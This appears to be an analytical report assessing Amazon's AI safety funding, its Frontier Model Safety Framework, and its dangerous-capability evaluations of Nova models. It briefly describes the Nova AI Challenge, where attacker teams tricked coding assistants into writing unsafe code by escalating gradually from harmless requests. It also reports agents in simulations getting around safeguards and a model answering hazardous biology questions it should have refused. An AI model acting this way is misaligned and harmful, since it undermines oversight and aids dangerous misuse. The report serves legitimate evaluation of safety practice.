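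In July 2025 the UK AI Security Institute launched the Alignment Project, which funds research on alignment, a subject the research section of Amazon's 2023 statement did not mention. The UK government's *AI Security Institute launches international coalition to safeguard AI development* put the fund at over £15 million, with grants of up to £1 million each. It also listed up to £5 million in AWS credits but did not make clear whether the £15 million included them.

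The fund received more than 800 applications, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. In February 2026 the institute announced the 60 projects it had chosen. By then, new partners had raised the fund's total to £27 million. The non-profit LawZero's project is an AI system in which one component proposes hypotheses and another checks them, in language that people can read. A team at Stanford is testing a training method that might make it easier to predict what a model will learn. Economists at Yale and MIT are studying how rules and incentives could keep AI systems under control.

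These are plans, and the institute didn't say how much of Amazon's credit the 60 projects would use. The limit is £5 million, but they could use far less if most of them are theoretical. The institute had also promised to open another round in summer 2026, but by August the UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project* described a similar programme that year as unlikely, although it still listed AWS as a supporter.

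Amazon joined the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for the safety of advanced AI, in May 2024. To join, it had to show that it was building or deploying frontier models and had a record of building in safeguards. Members share information about risks and ways to reduce them. The Forum's announcement mentioned no money from Amazon for the Forum or its safety research fund. Membership may well improve Amazon's own testing, but it isn't evidence that Amazon pays for testing by others.

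### The Nova AI Challenge

Amazon's clearest new payment to universities is for a competition on the security of AI systems that write software. In the first round, held in 2025, five teams built AI coding assistants and five built programs to attack them, according to *Amazon Nova AI Challenge* (2025), the company's paper on the event. Each team received $250,000 in sponsorship and cloud credits, and the four prize-winning finalists shared another $700,000 (Amazon's *Pushing the boundaries of secure AI*). The total was $3.2 million. Each team's support was roughly three times the cash in a typical Amazon Research Award.

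Each defending team built its assistant from a coding model that Amazon had made for the competition. An attacking program then talked with each assistant and tried to trick it into writing unsafe code. Amazon used a code-checking tool and human experts to identify the successful attacks. It also penalised assistants that refused too much, because otherwise a team could have won with one that refused everything.

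The best attackers began with harmless requests and gradually introduced the malicious part, which worked far better than a single prompt. The best defenders trained their assistants to reason about whether a request was safe before writing any code. Amazon concluded that an assistant could be both secure and useful, but its announcement included no success rates for either side, so readers can't tell how secure the winning assistants were.

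The competition also gave ten chosen academic teams access to models and to infrastructure for testing attacks at scale, which Amazon had not mentioned in its answer to the British question about model access. Gang Wang, who advised the winning defenders at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign, said most academic teams had no access to models of this calibre or to such infrastructure. But Amazon set the terms of access and the subject the teams worked on.

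Amazon offered the same sponsorship and prize money for a second round, on AI agents that write software. Teams could also use Nova Forge, a service for building customised versions of Nova, according to the University of Washington's *Amazon Nova AI Challenge returns with Nova Forge access for competing teams*. Amazon was due to name the winners in October 2026, but a web search found no announcement.

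### The investment in Anthropic

Amazon is also a major investor in Anthropic, which does a good deal of safety research. Whether the investment counts as funding that research depends on how directly the money has to reach it. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), which assesses AI companies, praised Anthropic's tests of whether models can do AI research on their own or scheme against their users. Amazon's capital helps pay for that work by keeping Anthropic in business, but it also helps Anthropic build and sell more powerful models. In return, Amazon gets a stake in the company and models to sell through its cloud service. Few people would call a shareholder in a drug company a funder of medical research, even though some of the money ends up there. The investment would be much easier to count as safety funding if Amazon had set part of it aside for that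 purpose, but as it stands, it is best described as backing for a company that does safety research.

### The Frontier Model Safety Framework

In February 2025, around the time of an AI summit in Paris, Amazon published a policy for deciding whether its strongest models are safe to release. This was not unusual. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counted twelve companies with such policies by that December. (METR is a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. It also commented on Amazon's policy while the company was writing it.)

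The framework covers three dangers and sets a critical capability threshold for each, meaning a level of ability at which Amazon will not release a model without suitable safeguards:

- For chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, a model crosses the threshold if its expert-level instruction would enable a non-expert to "reliably produce and deploy" one. The help must go materially beyond what public research and tools already offer, a difference known as uplift.
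- For cyber attacks, the model must enable a moderately skilled person, such as someone with an undergraduate's understanding of the subject, to find new and valuable security flaws and automate their exploitation.
- For automated AI research, the model must replace human researchers and fully automate the development and deployment of models that pose severe risks.

Amazon first tests the limits of what a model can do, using automated tests, expert red teams and uplift studies, which compare people who have the model with people who don't. If the model reaches a threshold, Amazon adds safeguards and tests whether they work. These safeguards include removing dangerous material from the training data, training the model to refuse, filtering its inputs and outputs, and protecting it from theft. Senior managers then decide whether to release the model.

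Amazon gives no figures for "reliably" or "material", so much depends on its own judgement, and it has an interest in selling the model. The third threshold is also very high, since a model that did nearly all of the research under a few human supervisors would not reach it. The ban covers only public release, but a company could get most of the benefit from an automated researcher by using it privately. The framework is therefore weakest on private use, where danger is most likely to arise inside Amazon.

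Amazon's framework has no threshold for loss of control, one of the two dangers that the Bletchley summit was called to discuss. *Unmitigated?* (2026), a study of how large companies respond to AI risks, quotes Google's framework of May 2024, which did include a level for models that could acquire resources and run copies of themselves.

Amazon promised to revisit the framework at least once a year and update it as necessary. A web search finds no revised version, and *Unmitigated?*, published in November 2026, still quotes the original. Amazon may have reviewed the framework and decided it needed no changes.

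### The tests of Nova Premier

Amazon first published a full set of results under the framework in July 2025. In *Evaluating the Critical Risks of Amazon's Nova Premier*, Krishna, Mehrabi and colleagues (2025) concluded that Nova Premier, then Amazon's most capable model, was safe for public release. All the named researchers work for Amazon, though two outside groups reviewed parts of the evidence.

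The weapons tests began with exam-style questions. Nova Premier scored 84% on hazardous biology and 66% on hazardous chemistry, slightly better than the earlier Nova Pro. The improvement was much larger in finding mistakes in laboratory procedures, where Premier scored 48% to Pro's 34% on one test and 23% to Pro's 10% on another. These tests use stand-ins for dangerous knowledge, so a high score is a reason to investigate further but doesn't prove that a model could help build a weapon.

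Nemesys Insights, an outside firm, then put 120 biology questions to Nova Premier, and three experts scored each answer without seeing each other's scores. The model answered 78 questions directly, including 44 that experts thought it should definitely have refused. Those 44 were 61% of the questions it should have refused. The direct answers averaged 8.7 out of 10 for accuracy but only 6.6 for completeness. Nemesys concluded from this limited study that the model routinely showed an ability that was "necessary but not sufficient" to cross the threshold for biological weapons.

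That conclusion is compatible with Amazon's decision, because an accurate but incomplete answer may not help a beginner much. But it is weak evidence that the model is "safe". The threshold depends on what a non-expert could do with the model's help, and the study measured only what experts thought of the model's answers. Krishna and colleagues referred to uplift studies but reported no comparison between people with and without the model.

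In the cyber tests, Nova Premier scored higher than Nova Pro on security knowledge but solved no more of 40 hacking puzzles. Amazon's own security staff also tried to get it to write malware and find unknown flaws, and judged, without giving scores, that it stayed below the threshold. In at least one puzzle, a safety filter stopped the model before it could produce the final attack. The framework calls for testing a model's full ability first and its safeguards afterwards, but a test with the filter on can't separate the two.

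METR raised a similar problem with the tests of automated research. Filters had also been active during a set of simulated research projects, so METR recommended repeating some of these tests without them, in case they had hidden what the model could do. METR still agreed that the model was below the threshold. It had checked the model's work on six machine-learning tasks and found every solution either broken or clearly worse than the reference solution.

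In those simulations, Amazon had several copies of a model work together or compete, while AI judges looked for unsafe behaviour such as getting around safeguards. The judges flagged 32.2% of Nova Premier's agents, compared with 17.4% of Nova Pro's. Amazon attributed the increase to the newer model's more complex behaviour and said that none of it crossed a critical threshold. The framework has no threshold for an agent that ignores its limits, so that was almost certain to be true.

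### Nova 2.0 Lite and the weapons study

The next report went further. In January 2026, Krishna, Memelli and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Nova 2.0 Lite model under Amazon's Frontier Model Safety Framework*, again found that a model was safe to release. Its scores on the automated tests were close to Nova Premier's:

| Test | Nova Pro | Nova Premier | Nova 2.0 Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazardous biology knowledge | 82% | 84% | 82% |
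| Hazardous chemistry knowledge | 63% | 66% | 71% |
| Errors in lab procedures, multiple choice | 34% | 48% | 49% |
| Errors in lab procedures, written answers | 11% | 23% | 24% |
| Difficult virology problems | 15% | 30% | 29% |

Expert virologists average 22.1% on the last test, even with internet access, so both of the newer models beat them.

This time, Nemesys ran a proper uplift study with nearly 800 participants. It found that Nova 2.0 Lite improved the technical side of plans for radiological attacks, which use radioactive material to harm people. Amazon added filters and monitoring in response, but still placed the model below the "overall" weapons threshold. The outside check on automated research was less thorough. METR again agreed with Amazon, but said it had relied mainly on results the company supplied.

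In July 2026 researchers from Amazon and Nemesys published *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty et al., 2026), a much fuller account of a similar study. They recruited 527 people with limited scientific training and asked them to plan attacks in fictional scenarios. One group had only a search engine, another had the model from the start, and a third planned without the model on the first day and revised their plans with it on the second. Experts scored the plans without knowing who had used the model.

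To count as material, an improvement had to be statistically significant, amount to at least a tenth of the scoring scale, and appear both in plans written with the model from the start and in plans revised with it later. Only the radiological plans met this standard. In chemistry, experts rated 69% of the sampled material as expert-level instruction or better, yet the model gave no material improvement over a search engine. Expert-sounding advice is therefore a poor measure of danger by itself, which is a good reason to be cautious about the earlier study of Nova Premier.

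Gupta and colleagues didn't name the model, but it was almost certainly Amazon's, because they reported changes to its core training. The radiological result makes Nova 2.0 Lite a likely candidate, although the number of participants differs. If it was the same model, the January verdict is hard to reconcile with the July paper, in which the radiological results exceeded all of the study's criteria. The framework's threshold refers to "a CBRN weapon", so crossing it for one type should be enough, regardless of the overall result. Amazon could reply that the model still wasn't reliable, since the most cautious of the experts' average estimates put the radiological plans' chance of delivering the weapon at about 23%.

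The study is still the best safety research Amazon has published since 2023. It set out its criteria in enough detail for other developers to use them, and its findings led to changes in a model before wide release. The researchers added examples of dangerous requests to the model's training and updated its filters. They reported that the model was below the thresholds when retested, but gave no retest scores in the main text. No one carried out any of the plans, so all the estimates of success are expert opinion.

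### Counting papers and scoring promises

Amazon also says it has produced over 500 "research papers, studies, and scientific blogs" on responsible AI. The total includes both original research and articles that may only explain it, so one project could appear twice. A blog post on fairness also counts as much as a weapons study with hundreds of participants. Without a list sorted by subject and type, readers can't tell from the total how much research Amazon does on severe risks.

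*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025), an outside assessment, scored 16 companies on 30 points drawn from their promises. Its weakness is that it used only what the companies had published by the end of 2024. Amazon got 66.7% overall, level with Meta and above the average of 53%, but behind Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and the top scorer, OpenAI. On the commitment to research societal risks, Amazon got three of four points, for safety research, privacy and protecting children. It missed the point for empowering its trust and safety teams, which only Google and Inflection received.

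The three points provide little evidence about the depth of Amazon's research. Wang and colleagues gave no partial credit, and they found this commitment so vague that they awarded points for the minimum they thought defensible. Meta, for example, got the point on children for working with child-protection groups, even though encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse. The missing point is equally hard to interpret, since a company could have a powerful safety team and not publish the evidence. Amazon also earned its point for safety research before it had published the framework, the weapons studies or anything from the Nova AI Challenge, which all came after the cut-off. Under the same rules, they would not have earned it another point.
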